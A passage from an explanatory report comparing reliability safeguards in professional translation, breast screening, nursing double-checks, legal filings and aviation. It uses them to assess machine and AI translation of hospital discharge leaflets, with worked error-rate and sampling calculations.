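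Most of the benefit came from the critic's first comment, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This would make the method easy to use, since a user could ask a second system for just one specific objection to an answer. The objection is useful if it leads to something the user can check. In programming, for example, a critic can supply an input that makes the code fail, and anyone who can run the program can try it.

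*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) proposes that people accept a model's answer only if it passes checks with a known limit on how often a false claim gets through. If a false claim has at most a 20% chance of passing each check, regardless of the earlier results, it has at most a 0.8% chance of passing three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). The difficulty is finding checks that a non-expert can carry out, such as searching for a court case by name.

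None of these debate experiments used translations, where the judge would be least able to check. A nurse who knows no Somali can only decide whom to believe when a critic objects that a Somali sentence has the wrong verb ending. But if the critic objects that the backtranslation lacks the line about rescue medication, she can compare it with the English original, then ask someone who reads Somali whether the line is also missing from the translated leaflet.

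## Reliability standards in professional translation

A nurse who asks a translator to check a Somali leaflet still can't judge the translator's work, and neither can anyone else who buys a translation into a language they don't read. The profession deals with this by controlling who does the work, how many qualified people compare it with the original, and what records they keep, none of which the client can see. Most of the written rules come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. Translation companies adopt the rules voluntarily and can pay an outside auditor to certify that they comply.

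### The steps of ISO 17100

The main standard for translation services is ISO 17100. ISO (2015) wrote it for companies, freelancers and in-house departments alike. A hospital leaflet would go through these steps:

1. The company assigns a translator who has a degree in translation, a degree in another subject plus two years of full-time translating, or five years of full-time translating. It must keep documents that prove this.
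2. The translator translates the leaflet, then checks the whole text for omissions, changes of meaning and language errors.
3. A reviser, who needs the same qualifications and experience in the subject, compares the translation with the English.
4. If the client has ordered a review, a specialist in the subject reads the translation without the English.
5. If the client has ordered proofreading, someone reads the revised text again before printing.
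6. The project manager confirms that the leaflet meets the agreed specifications.
7. The company deals with complaints, corrects errors and stores the project file.

Revision matters most for errors that a reader can't see. Someone who reads only the translation may miss an omission, such as the lost line about rescue medication, but a reviser also has the source text, where the line appears. The translator's own check is weaker because someone who misread a term once may misread it again. A second person is more likely to read it differently, though both may get it wrong if neither has heard of a nasogastric tube.

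The client can't tell from the leaflet whether anyone revised it, so a company could save money by skipping the revision. Records make a skipped revision harder to hide, because a hospital manager who knows no Somali can still ask who revised the leaflet and what qualifications that person had, and an auditor can check the answer against the file. A company that passes the work to a freelancer is still responsible for meeting the standard.

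ISO distinguishes a correction, which fixes an error, from corrective action, which removes its cause. Replacing "test tube" in one leaflet is a correction. Finding out that the company's glossary had no entry for nasogastric tubes, and adding one, is corrective action and also protects the next family. Both depend on somebody noticing the error.

The standard also sets no limit on the residual error rate, which is the share of outputs still wrong after all the checks. If a translator's draft of a long manual has 40 errors and the translator's own check removes half, the reviser receives a text with 20. A reviser who catches 60% of those leaves eight errors in the manual, while one who catches 10% leaves 18. A company with either reviser has followed every step and can show an auditor the same paperwork. A client can therefore infer from an ISO 17100 certificate that a second person compared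 the texts, but not how many errors that person missed. The number can be large, since up to 59% of the professional translations in Seattle had an impactful error, depending on the language.

A translation service can also fall short of a standard because its own rules are stricter. *ISO standards and working processes at the United Nations language services* (Barros, 2017), written by a senior UN reviser, compares the UN's practice in New York with the ISO standard. The language services met 47.5% of the requirements fully, 47.5% partly and 5% not at all. They met one requirement only partly because the UN demanded a degree from its in-house translators, whereas ISO accepts five years' experience instead.

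A more serious shortfall was that the services had a second person revise only the work of junior translators, mainly to train them. Barros also contacted nine private companies that already had ISO certificates. The three that replied described compulsory revision of every translation as one of the most challenging changes. Her study is from 2017 and three companies are a tiny sample, but the difficulty is easy to understand, since revision means paying a second qualified person to read everything.

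### What is changing in 2025 and 2026

The 2015 edition of ISO 17100, which ISO last confirmed in 2020, remains current. According to ISO, a working group has prepared a draft of a second edition, which is still at an early stage. The 2015 edition doesn't cover machine translation that a person then corrects, although many companies now work that way.

One of the main disputes Balbo describes in *Planned Revision of ISO 17100* is whether correcting a machine's draft counts as translating or revising. If it counts as revising, software can replace the first translator, and one person's reading satisfies a rule that used to require two qualified people. If it counts as translating, a second person must still revise the result, and the client saves less.

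Critics also told ISO that its qualification rules are Eurocentric and don't suit languages with few resources. A translator can't take a degree in Somali translation where no university teaches it, and five years of full-time experience is hard to get where there is little paid work. Strict rules may leave a hospital with no translator who meets them, but looser rules would make a certificate weaker evidence of competence in the languages where software fails most often.

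### Correcting a machine's draft

Companies that offer post-editing, in which a qualified person corrects machine translation, can seek certification under a separate standard, ISO 18587. ISO (2017) distinguishes full post-editing, which is meant to produce a text comparable to a human translation, from light post-editing, which is meant only to produce one that readers can understand. The standard's requirements apply to full post-editing. A client who orders "post-edited" leaflets without naming the level may therefore get a text that is understandable but that nobody tried to make comparable to a human translation.

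According to the standard's introduction, no machine translation system produces output equal to human translation. That was a reasonable general statement in 2017, but the Seattle results make it look doubtful for Spanish, though not for Somali.

A post-editor corrects a machine's draft against the source text. The draft saves typing, but it can also influence the person correcting it. A translator who starts with an empty page has to work out what a nasogastric tube is before writing anything, while a post-editor sees a well-formed phrase and has to notice if it is wrong. Psychologists call the influence of a first suggestion anchoring. Antonio Toral found in *Post-editese* (2019) that post-edited texts had simpler language and stayed closer to the patterns of the source than human translations written from scratch. This shows that drafts affect the final text, but not that post-editors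 miss serious errors more often.

Better software could make the problem worse for a while, since people may check less carefully when they rarely find mistakes. To guard against this, a post-editor could read the English sentence and decide what it must convey before looking at the machine's draft. This resembles the advice that doctors commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, though the evidence for that advice was modest.

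ISO is revising this standard too. Crossley, in *ISO 18587*, reports that the experts wanted to replace "machine translation" with "non-human translation", to include general language models, but at first dropped the idea because it would change the title and scope. DIN (2026), the German standards body, now lists the draft as "Post-editing of non-human translation output". The draft has a clause on revision and appendices on generative AI, software that estimates translation quality, and how to decide whether a text suits machine translation.

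The 2017 edition has no separate clause on revision among its production steps, so the new clause could matter a great deal if it requires a second reader rather than merely allowing one. Crossley expected publication in October 2026, but DIN is taking public comments on the draft until 11 November 2026, so the final text will come after that. The 2017 requirements apply until it is published.

### Courts, clinics and live speech

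Legal translation has had its own standard, ISO 20771, since 2020. It adds requirements for legal knowledge and continuing training, and does not cover machine translation, even when a person corrects it. This knowledge matters because legal terms belong to particular legal systems. A translator can know the everyday equivalent of "bail" in another language and still mislead a defendant whose country has no bail system.

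Spoken translation has separate standards, including ISO 20228 for legal interpreting (2019) and ISO 21998 for healthcare interpreting (2020). Nobody can revise an interpreter's sentence before the listener hears it, so these standards rely more on the interpreter's training, preparation and conduct. An interpreter can ask a doctor to explain an unfamiliar term, and in a long court hearing a second interpreter may listen for mistakes while waiting to take over. Slator's *ISO 18841 Interpreting Standard* reports that a new edition of the general interpreting standard explicitly excludes AI-driven interpreting. A hospital therefore can't cite that standard as evidence that its voice translation app is suitable.

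### Counting errors with the Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Clients who want to know how good the translations are, not just how a company makes them, can pay an independent evaluator to score a sample. ISO 5060, *Translation services: Evaluation of translation output* (2024), gives guidance on evaluating human translations, post-edited texts and raw machine output. The evaluator compares each translation with its source, classifies the errors and adds up penalty points. Unlike a reviser, the evaluator aims to produce a rating, which helps the client decide whether to accept the translation.

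The method draws on the Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a catalogue of translation errors that researchers in a European Union project began developing in the 2010s. Slator's *New ISO Standard 5060 Focuses on Human Evaluation to Ensure Translation Quality* reports that ISO matched its seven main error types to the top level of MQM. Invented examples from a discharge leaflet show what they cover:

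| Error type | Example |
|---|---|
| Terminology | The leaflet uses two names for the same feeding pump |
| Accuracy | A line about medication is missing |
| Linguistic conventions | A verb has the wrong ending |
| Style | A simple instruction becomes long and stiff |
| Locale conventions | Readers take 3/4 to mean 3 April, not 4 March |
| Audience appropriateness | A leaflet for parents uses a term only doctors know |
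| Design and markup | The last line of a warning falls outside its box |

Evaluators judge an error's severity separately from its type, because a seemingly trivial error, such as a wrong date format, could make a family miss an operation or give a drug a month late. They grade each error as minor, major or critical. A critical error is one that could cause serious harm if someone acts on it.

In a common version of the formula, a minor error costs 1 point, a major one 5 and a critical one 25. For a text of *N* words, the score is

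penalty points per 1,000 words = (1,000 / *N*) × Σ (number of errors × severity weight × type weight).

A lower score is better. A client can use the type weights to make, for example, accuracy count for more than style. If all types count equally, the weights are 1 and do not affect the score.

Suppose an evaluator scores a patient handbook and a short leaflet:

| Text | Errors | Points | Length | Points per 1,000 words |
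|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook | 1 critical | 25 | 5,000 words | 5 |
| Leaflet | 3 minor, 1 major | 3 + 5 = 8 | 250 words | 32 |

A hospital that accepts up to 10 error points per 1,000 words would print the handbook and reject the leaflet, even though the handbook's one error might tell parents to check a test tube before each feeding, while the leaflet might contain only three clumsy phrases and the wrong name for a department.

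A heavier penalty for critical errors doesn't solve this. A critical error would need a weight of 160 for the handbook to match the leaflet's score of 32, and a longer handbook would dilute even that penalty. If the limit is *T* points per 1,000 words, an otherwise perfect text with one critical error of weight *w* passes if it has at least 1,000 × *w* / *T* words. With a limit of 10, that is 2,500 words at a weight of 25 and 16,000 words at a weight of 160.

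The formula measures error density, which is a sensible way to judge how much work a text still needs. But getting the other 4,990 words right doesn't protect a parent who follows a wrong feeding instruction, so critical errors need a separate rule under which a single one fails the text, whatever its score.

Someone has to decide in advance which errors are critical. The client and the translation company can do this together, according to *What is ISO 5060 2024* by ATC, a British association of translation companies. This is one of the few steps where a client who can't read the translation has knowledge the translator may lack. A nurse can mark the doses, the tube check and the symptoms that call for an ambulance in the English leaflet. The reviser then knows where a small slip would be dangerous, and the evaluator knows which errors mean the text must fail.

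The rule applies only to text the evaluator reads, and ISO 5060 allows sampling to save time. An evaluator who reads 1,000 of the handbook's 5,000 words has a 20% chance of seeing the sentence with the critical error. Sampling can show a hospital whether a supplier's work is generally good, but it can't show that a particular document is free of critical errors. A hospital could improve the chance of finding such errors by having someone check every passage the nurse has marked and sample the rest.

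Evaluators also disagree about severity. In one Seattle leaflet, "lethargy" in a list of reasons to call the doctor became "excessive sleeping". The scoring guide in Martos and colleagues gives this as an example of an error with an unclear effect on care. One evaluator might call it minor because lethargic children do sleep a lot, while another might call it major because a lethargic child can be awake but limp and unresponsive. In a leaflet of 243 words, the median length in Seattle, the error would score 4 points per 1,000 words if minor and 21 if major, so a hospital with a limit of 10 would accept or reject the leaflet depending on who scored it.

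Training helps, but qualified people can still disagree widely, as the radiologists in Heidelberg did when they barely agreed on which reports were good. A client comparing two suppliers should therefore have the same people score both, preferably without knowing which supplier produced which translation. Human scoring is slow, while software can produce quality scores in seconds.

### Examinations and sworn translators

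Individual translators can also earn certification. The American Translators Association runs the best-known examination in the United States. Candidates translate short passages under supervision, and graders deduct points for each error according to its effect, up to 16 for the worst. A passage with 18 or more error points fails. Typically, fewer than one in five candidates have passed.

Even so, a candidate could make one 16-point error and pass, provided the rest of the passage was nearly perfect. Graders add up errors much as MQM does, so a passing total can likewise include a single dangerous mistake. The oral test for federal court interpreters has a pass mark of 80%, so a certified interpreter may have missed a fifth of the scored words and phrases. This doesn't mean that interpreters get a fifth of a normal hearing wrong, because the examiners deliberately choose difficult material.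 Passing shows that someone reached a certain level of skill, but it doesn't measure how often they make errors in later work, when they may be tired and in a hurry.

Examinations are also unavailable in many languages, because they need enough candidates and qualified graders to be worth running. The American Translators Association offers no examination in Somali. A clinic can ask for a certified Spanish translator, but it has to judge a Somali translator by experience, references or a vendor's own test.

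Many countries authorize translators to produce official versions of documents such as birth certificates and court judgments. Courts authorize them in Germany, and the foreign ministry does in Spain. The sworn translator signs and stamps the translation to confirm that it is complete and accurate. An official who can't read the original can then hold the translator responsible for errors, and a translator who signs carelessly risks losing the authorization. But the stamp doesn't mean that anyone else has checked the translation, so a misread date can end up in the official version.

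The United States has no national system of this kind. Its immigration rules require a full English translation of any foreign document, with the translator's signed statement that it is complete and accurate and that they are competent to translate. The translator needs no examination or licence. A relative or a notary's assistant could paste an asylum statement into a translation app and sign the required statement. An official who reads only English would have no easy way to notice an error, such as "I" changed to "we".

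### Translating a questionnaire for a clinical trial

Drug companies go much further when they translate questionnaires for clinical trials, in which patients rate symptoms such as pain or tiredness. If the Polish version of a question is slightly stronger than the English one, Polish patients may appear to be less ill, and the error can distort the result of the whole trial. Guidelines that a task force of ISPOR, a society for health economics and outcomes research, published in 2005 describe the usual procedure:

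1. Two translators each translate the questionnaire without consulting the other.
2. The team compares their versions and combines them into one.
3. Another translator, who hasn't seen the original, translates this version back into English.
4. The team compares the backtranslation with the original, and compares the different language versions with one another.
5. An interviewer goes through the questionnaire with about five to eight patients and asks what each question means to them.
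6. The team makes final changes, proofreads the text and writes a report on its decisions.

In the first step, the translators work independently because a second source is most useful when it is independent of the first. Differences between their translations show the team which passages to check. Someone who had no part in the first translation then does the backtranslation, which makes it less likely to hide an error than a backtranslation by software of its own output.

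Asking patients in interviews what they understood can reveal problems that no comparison of texts would. An American questionnaire might ask whether a patient can walk several blocks. Two translators could agree on a literal version, and the backtranslation would match the original exactly. But a patient from a village without blocks would have to guess the distance.

This procedure takes weeks or months. That is worthwhile for a trial because thousands of people may answer the same questions. If the work cost $5,000 and 1,000 patients used the result, it would cost $5 per patient. Using the same procedure for a leaflet that a doctor writes for one child would cost $5,000, and the leaflet would arrive long after the child had gone home.

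Many discharge leaflets contain only standard text that staff can reuse for other children. In the Seattle sample, this was true of 27 of the 34 instructions. The researchers skipped duplicates to get a varied sample, so the share among all leaflets may differ. A hospital could translate each standard text once, have a second person revise it, test it with a few parents and then hand it out for years. Translators and interpreters would then have more time for the sentences a doctor adds for a particular patient.

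### The American rule on human review

In American healthcare, some human review of machine translation is a legal duty. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programs that receive federal money. The Department of Health and Human Services spelled out what this means for translation in a regulation that took effect in July 2024. As Martos and colleagues summarize it, a hospital may not use automated translation without human review in any of three situations:

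- The text is "critical to the rights, benefits, or meaningful access" of someone who uses a language other than English.
- Accuracy is essential.
- The source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

Any one of the three situations is enough to require review by a qualified human translator. The instruction about the nasogastric tube falls under at least two, since it is technical and a mistake could kill a child. A notice that the cafeteria closes at six probably falls under none. Users who can't judge the translation can still tell whether it needs review, because that depends on the source text and what is at stake. A nurse, for example, can decide that accuracy is essential by reading the English.

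The rule doesn't specify how the translator should carry out the review or how many errors may remain, so a qualified translator who skims ten leaflets in ten minutes may technically comply. It also lets hospitals decide when language counts as complex, which gives hospitals that want to save money a reason to interpret the term narrowly.

Some professional advice is looser than the rule. Kokorelias and colleagues divide medical communication into three levels of risk. They would allow AI translation for scheduling and other administrative notices after basic checks, and would require professional interpreters for consent, complex diagnoses and end-of-life conversations. They put routine discharge instructions at the middle level, where a clinician or other staff member verifies the translation and a bilingual person checks it "if feasible". An American hospital that followed this advice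 for a leaflet about drug doses could break the rule, which has no exception for staff who can't find a translator.

In March 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made English the official language of the United States. It revoked a 2000 order that had told agencies to plan services for people with limited English, but it let agencies keep their existing services. In July 2025 the Department of Justice withdrew its earlier guidance on language access. Its new guidance encouraged agencies to cut non-essential multilingual services and to consider responsible use of AI and machine translation as a cheaper way to communicate.

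This guidance doesn't cancel the duty to review medical translations. An executive order can't repeal a law that Congress passed, and the health department would need to follow a formal procedure to change its regulation. Martos and colleagues still described the review requirement as binding in September 2025. The following month, a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the same regulation that concerned gender identity. But the department can enforce a rule less without changing it, so a patient's protection depends partly on whether anyone investigates complaints.

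### When the alternative is no translation

The strictest translation rule does not protect a family if it means they go home with a leaflet in English. According to Martos and colleagues, a professional translation usually takes several days, though in exceptional circumstances it can arrive within 90 to 120 minutes. About 25 million people in the United States speak English less than very well. Few patients in this group receive discharge instructions in their own language, so the choice is often between an immediate machine translation and no translation.

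This is the best argument for using AI translation without waiting for a professional. Its force depends on how often the translation is wrong and how much harm a wrong one does. Imagine that 10% of families make a serious mistake at home if they get no leaflet they can read, 2% if they get a correct one, and 20% if they get one with an impactful error. If *e* is the share of leaflets with such an error, machine translation is safer than nothing when

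0.02 × (1 − *e*) + 0.20 × *e* < 0.10,

which means when *e* is below about 44%. In Seattle, 24% of the program's Spanish instructions had an impactful error. At that rate, about six families in 100 would make a serious mistake, compared with ten without a leaflet. For Somali, where the share was 97%, the figure would be about 19. The same policy would help Spanish-speaking families and nearly double the number of serious mistakes among Somali ones.

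Researchers have measured the error rates in this example but not the three rates of harm, and the result depends heavily on them. If a leaflet with an error caused only 8% of families to make a serious mistake, even the Somali translations would be better than nothing. That could be true if most errors only delay care, or if a flawed leaflet still conveys nine out of ten instructions. A hospital that wants to use this argument needs current error rates for the language it is translating into.

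Kokorelias and colleagues add that even imperfect AI translation often reassures patients, while clinicians worry about errors. This reassurance helps a patient who would otherwise have been frightened and alone, but it is dangerous if it stops a parent from phoning the ward.

Defenders of professional standards can also reply that a translation app should often be compared with a telephone interpreter rather than with no translation at all. An interpreter can read an English leaflet aloud in the family's language before they leave, and the parents can take notes or ask what a word means. The interpreter can then ask them to explain the instructions in their own words, a method known as teach-back. If a mother describes checking a test tube, someone will notice the mistake. Teach-back through the same app is less dependable, because the app may mistranslate her answer too, or turn her wrong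 word back into the right one.

A stopgap also risks becoming permanent. Once every family receives a leaflet, a manager may have less reason to pay for translators, particularly if nobody counts the errors. This prediction about hospitals may be wrong, and the money could equally go to human review, which Martos and colleagues expect to take less time as the software improves.

A hospital can handle different parts of a document differently. It can hand out professionally translated standard texts, have an interpreter go through anything the doctor has added, and send a written translation of the additions later. If it has to use an unreviewed machine translation in the meantime, it can print the English beside it and put a telephone number at the top. It can also include a notice in the family's language, which a person has translated and checked in advance, explaining that software produced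 the text, that it may contain mistakes, and that someone who speaks their language will answer if they call.

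## Reliability standards in medicine, law and engineering

ISO 17100 requires a second person to compare every translation with its source, but it sets no limit on how many errors that person may miss. A second check is worth most when the two people miss different errors:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses | first misses).

If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors, 4% get past both when their misses are independent (0.2 × 0.2), but 20% still do when they miss the same errors. Researchers have measured how close real pairs come to independence in two routine hospital checks, one of mammograms and one of medication doses.

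### Two radiologists for one X-ray

A woman who attends breast screening can't judge whether a radiologist has read her mammogram correctly, so many programmes have two radiologists read each one. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) covers 99,013 mammograms from a Dutch region where neither radiologist knew the other's decision. Each of the 13 radiologists read at least 10,000 mammograms a year.

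The first reader called back 2,928 women for further tests, and 616 of them had cancer. The second reader called back another 612, of whom 82 had cancer. The second reading raised the number of cancers found by 13%. It also produced 530 more false alarms, or about six for each additional cancer, compared with fewer than four per cancer for the first reader.

Another 162 cancers were found between screenings. Including these and six that other staff had flagged, there were 866 known cancers. The first reader found 71% of them and missed 250. The second reader found 82 of those 250, less than half the 178 that a reader who independently found 71% of them would have added.

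Some of the later cancers were probably invisible at screening, so no reader could have found them. Coolen and colleagues also say they can't rule out that radiologists read differently when they know a colleague will look too. Some of the small cancers the second reader found might never have harmed the patient.

*Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms* reports a smaller gain. Among 28,636 women, double reading found 148 cancers and single reading 137, a difference that could be due to chance. Two readers also miss many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites detection rates of 70% to 72% for the German programme, which uses double reading.

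### Two nurses for one dose

Many hospitals require an independent double-check before nurses give certain drugs, in which two nurses separately confirm details such as the drug and the dose. A randomized trial from March 2026, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking*, compared this with a check by one nurse. In simulations, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medication in which researchers had planted errors. Single nurses caught 66.3% of the errors and pairs caught 77.7%.

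The table compares these results and the Dutch ones with what independent checkers would achieve.

| Check | Missed by one person | Missed by two, if independent | Actually missed by two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication errors, simulated | 33.7% | 11.4% | 22.3% |
| Breast cancers, Dutch screening | 28.9% | 8.3% | 19.4% |

In both cases, about twice as many errors got past two people as would have if their mistakes were independent. The second check still caught about a third of the errors that one person alone would have missed.

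Only experienced nurses caught more of the errors in pairs than alone, 83% compared with 63%. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73% alone and 67% in pairs, though that fall could be due to chance. These newer nurses also did worse as the first checker in a pair than when they checked alone, perhaps because they expected the other nurse to catch any mistakes, which psychologists call social loafing. Pairs took about five minutes longer to check each set of medications.

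Checks on real wards are often less independent. One nurse may say that the syringe holds five milligrams of morphine, and the other then looks for that amount. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers watched nurses give 3,563 doses for which the rules required an independent double-check. The nurses checked independently for only 36 of them. For more than 90%, one nurse had told the other what to expect. Double-checked doses contained about as many errors as the rest.

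Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, time pressure and the lack of a second nurse made proper checks less likely. These pressures are worst in an emergency. In *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*, 29 errors could still have been caught when the nurses double-checked, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 of those cases, the nurses had checked the incorrect step together without noticing the error.

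A translation reviser works more like the second nurse in Sydney than the second Dutch radiologist, because the reviser sees the first translator's wording before forming a view. Having two translators work separately on a clinical trial questionnaire is closer to blind double reading. To measure how many errors its reviser catches, a hospital could have another translator plant a few in a draft and count how many remain after revision. The hospital's manager could understand the result without reading either language.

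### A lawyer's duty to verify

Often only one lawyer checks a client's legal work, but that lawyer is accountable for it. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments have support. The client doesn't have to know whether a cited precedent exists. If it is invented, the court can punish the lawyer, whether the citation came from a database, an assistant or a chatbot.

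In July 2024, the American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. According to LawNext's *In First Ethics Ruling on Gen AI* (2024), lawyers should never submit AI output "without an appropriate degree of independent verification or review", and how much is appropriate depends on the tool and the task. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of the technology, or help from someone who has it.

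ABA Journal's *Take heed before using AI, according to new opinion* summarizes the duty more strictly, as independently verifying all information obtained from AI. For citations, this stricter reading is safer, because a spot check can miss an invented case. A lawyer who uses a specialized research tool and looks up only ten of its 60 citations might seem to have done "an appropriate degree" of verification, but would not meet the stricter standard.

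The ABA's opinions are advisory, and each state sets the binding rules. Its opinion on generative AI also covers supervising others in the firm who use AI, according to National Law Review's *New ABA Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*. A partner can't meet the duty simply by assigning the brief to a junior lawyer.

In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*, decided by the High Court in London in June 2025, a solicitor had filed documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that did not exist. He had relied on research his client had done using AI. The court found it extraordinary that the lawyer had depended on his client for legal research and not the other way round. It warned that penalties could range from a public reprimand to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police.

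Litigation also has a check that most translation lacks, because the opposing lawyer knows the law, reads the filing and gains by finding a mistake. Nobody checks a contract or a letter of advice in this way, so a mistake may go unnoticed until a dispute years later. The client can then sue for malpractice, but needs another lawyer to show that the advice was negligent and caused the loss. Liability gives lawyers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't help clients tell whether the advice they receive is wrong.

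### Failure rates for aircraft and machinery

Aviation regulators limit how often each kind of failure may happen. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, explains its limits for the systems of large airplanes in *AC 25.1309-1B*. Under these limits, failures with worse effects must be rarer.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest average rate, roughly |
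|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | One in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | One in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | One in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | One in a billion flight hours |

The last figure comes from the accident record. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, aircraft systems had caused about four accidents in every 10 million flight hours, and the new objective was less than one. A large aircraft was assumed to have about 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so each failure was allowed only a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours.

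Each class of fault has its own limit, so an airline can't make up for a catastrophic fault with thousands of well-made seats, whereas in a translation score the correct text in a long handbook can offset a critical error.

The FAA also says that no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If engineers can't show that several failures are independent, they count as a single failure. Suppose, with invented figures, that an aircraft has two control channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both channels fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both channels, such as the loss of a shared power supply, both fail about once in 10 million hours, or about 1,000 times as often.

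When the FAA judges whether an aircraft is safe, it uses numerical estimates to supplement engineering judgment, and it accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system. Software manufacturers therefore have to show that they wrote down the requirements, checked the design against them and corrected the errors they found. The work has to be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm.

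IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems in places such as factories, uses a similar scale with four "safety integrity levels". At level 1, a system that operates only in an emergency must fail less than once in every ten times it is needed. The limit becomes ten times stricter with each level, so a level 4 system must fail less than once in 10,000 times. For systems in constant use, the limits run from one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours at level 1 to one in 100 million hours at level 4.

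The standard also requires a more independent safety assessment when a failure could do more harm. A colleague who did not work on the design may be enough at level 1, but level 4 requires a separate organization. The owner of a chemical plant usually can't judge the design, and so relies on the independent assessor as a patient relies on the second radiologist.

These safeguards can fail too. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a wrong reading from one sensor. Boeing had underrated the severity of this failure in its safety assessment because it assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. A hospital makes the same kind of assumption if it classes a mistranslation as minor because it expects a nurse or parent to notice it.

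### How many clean cases prove a low error rate

A hospital that sets a limit for dangerous errors also needs evidence that its software meets the limit. Suppose reviewers check *n* translations and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that still has at least a 5% chance of producing it satisfies

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

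Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* cases without a failure, one can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The exact formula gives a slightly lower figure for very small samples.

| Clean cases | Error rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 148 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

ChatGPT-4 made no potentially harmful errors in 12 translations in Massachusetts, but its true rate of such errors could still have been one in five. All 100 of Claude's Spanish translations in Boston were acceptable, which shows only that its failure rate there was probably below 3%. Even if all 148 Seattle sections in a language had been free of errors, the true rate could still have been one error in 50 sections.

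To show that fewer than one leaflet in 10,000 is dangerous, bilingual reviewers must check about 30,000 leaflets and find no dangerous errors. At ten minutes each, that takes 5,000 hours. If they find one such error, they must check about 47,000 leaflets in total. If reviewers catch only 80% of dangerous errors, finding none in 30,000 leaflets shows only that the rate of dangerous leaflets is below about one in 8,000.

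Engineers can't prove by this method that an aircraft meets aviation's strictest limit, because that would take three billion flight hours without the failure, or 1,000 years for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year. They instead calculate the rate from the measured failure rates of the parts, so they have to know whether those parts fail independently.

A hospital could test translation software and the person who revises its output separately. If the software made a dangerous error in 1% of leaflets and the reviser missed 10% of those, one leaflet in 1,000 would still be dangerous. Testing the two stages separately would take far fewer leaflets than testing the end result. But the hospital would have to measure the reviser's miss rate on errors made by that software. A reviser who catches 90% of a junior translator's mistakes may catch a smaller share of the software's,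 because the software's mistakes are more fluent.

### When the model or its users change

The rule of three assumes that the tested cases are a random sample of those to come and that the system stays the same. Breast screening shows how a new software version can break the second assumption. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to screening with AI. According to Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases*, the software's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the mammogram, and the software also marked suspicious areas for them.

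Few AI products have better evidence behind them than the one tested in the mammography trial. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the trial found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, and that AI reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. According to HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026), the rate of cancers that appeared between screenings was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. These rates showed that screening with AI was not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance.

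The product was Transpara, and its maker has since released a new version. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 Norwegian screening examinations. The new version was better overall. It gave the highest risk score to 689 of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 642 for the old one. But it gave a lower score to 11 cancers that the old version had scored highest.

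Of the 200 cancers that screening had missed, the new version raised 23 to the highest score and lowered 24 from it. The total with the highest score barely changed, from 90 to 89, so a summary would not show these shifts. For nearly a quarter of these women, whether the software marked them as high risk depended on which version was in use.

The new version also gave the highest score to 963 of the 3,071 women whom radiologists had called back unnecessarily, up from 774. If a programme installed the update but kept its old cut-off, its results would therefore shift for everyone at once. None of this means the new version is worse, but the trial did not test the new version.

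A change of users can weaken the evidence just as much. Suppose, with invented figures, that a program makes dangerous errors in 0.01% of Spanish leaflets and 5% of Somali ones. If 99% of the test leaflets are Spanish and the rest are Somali, the program's overall rate of dangerous errors is about 0.06%. In a clinic where 30% of the leaflets are Somali and the rest are Spanish, the rate is about 1.5%, roughly 25 times as high. The original test was conducted honestly, but its result applies to a different group of patients.

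Hospitals can install a particular version of an AI system and test a new one before they switch. People who use a public chatbot usually get whatever version the company is running that day, and may not know when it changes. They can't tell whether last year's evidence, or even their own experience from last month, still applies.

### What AI products offer a non-expert

Medicine, law and aviation protect clients in much the same ways, though none of the three has every protection in full. The table compares their protections with those of a general chatbot or translation app.

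| | Breast screening | Court filings | Airliners | General AI app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified producer | Certified radiologist | Licensed lawyer | Approved manufacturer | No licence; test scores for the model |
| Independent checker | Second radiologist | Opposing lawyer and judge | Regulator and separate reviewers | None for a given answer |
| Graded severity | Grades of suspicion | Little | Classes from minor to catastrophic | Usually none |
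| Tolerated error rate | Targets for the whole programme | None | A limit for each class | Usually none |
| Records | Images and readings | Signed filings | Design and maintenance files | Chat history |
| Liability | Hospital or doctor | Lawyer | Manufacturer and airline | Limited by the terms of use |
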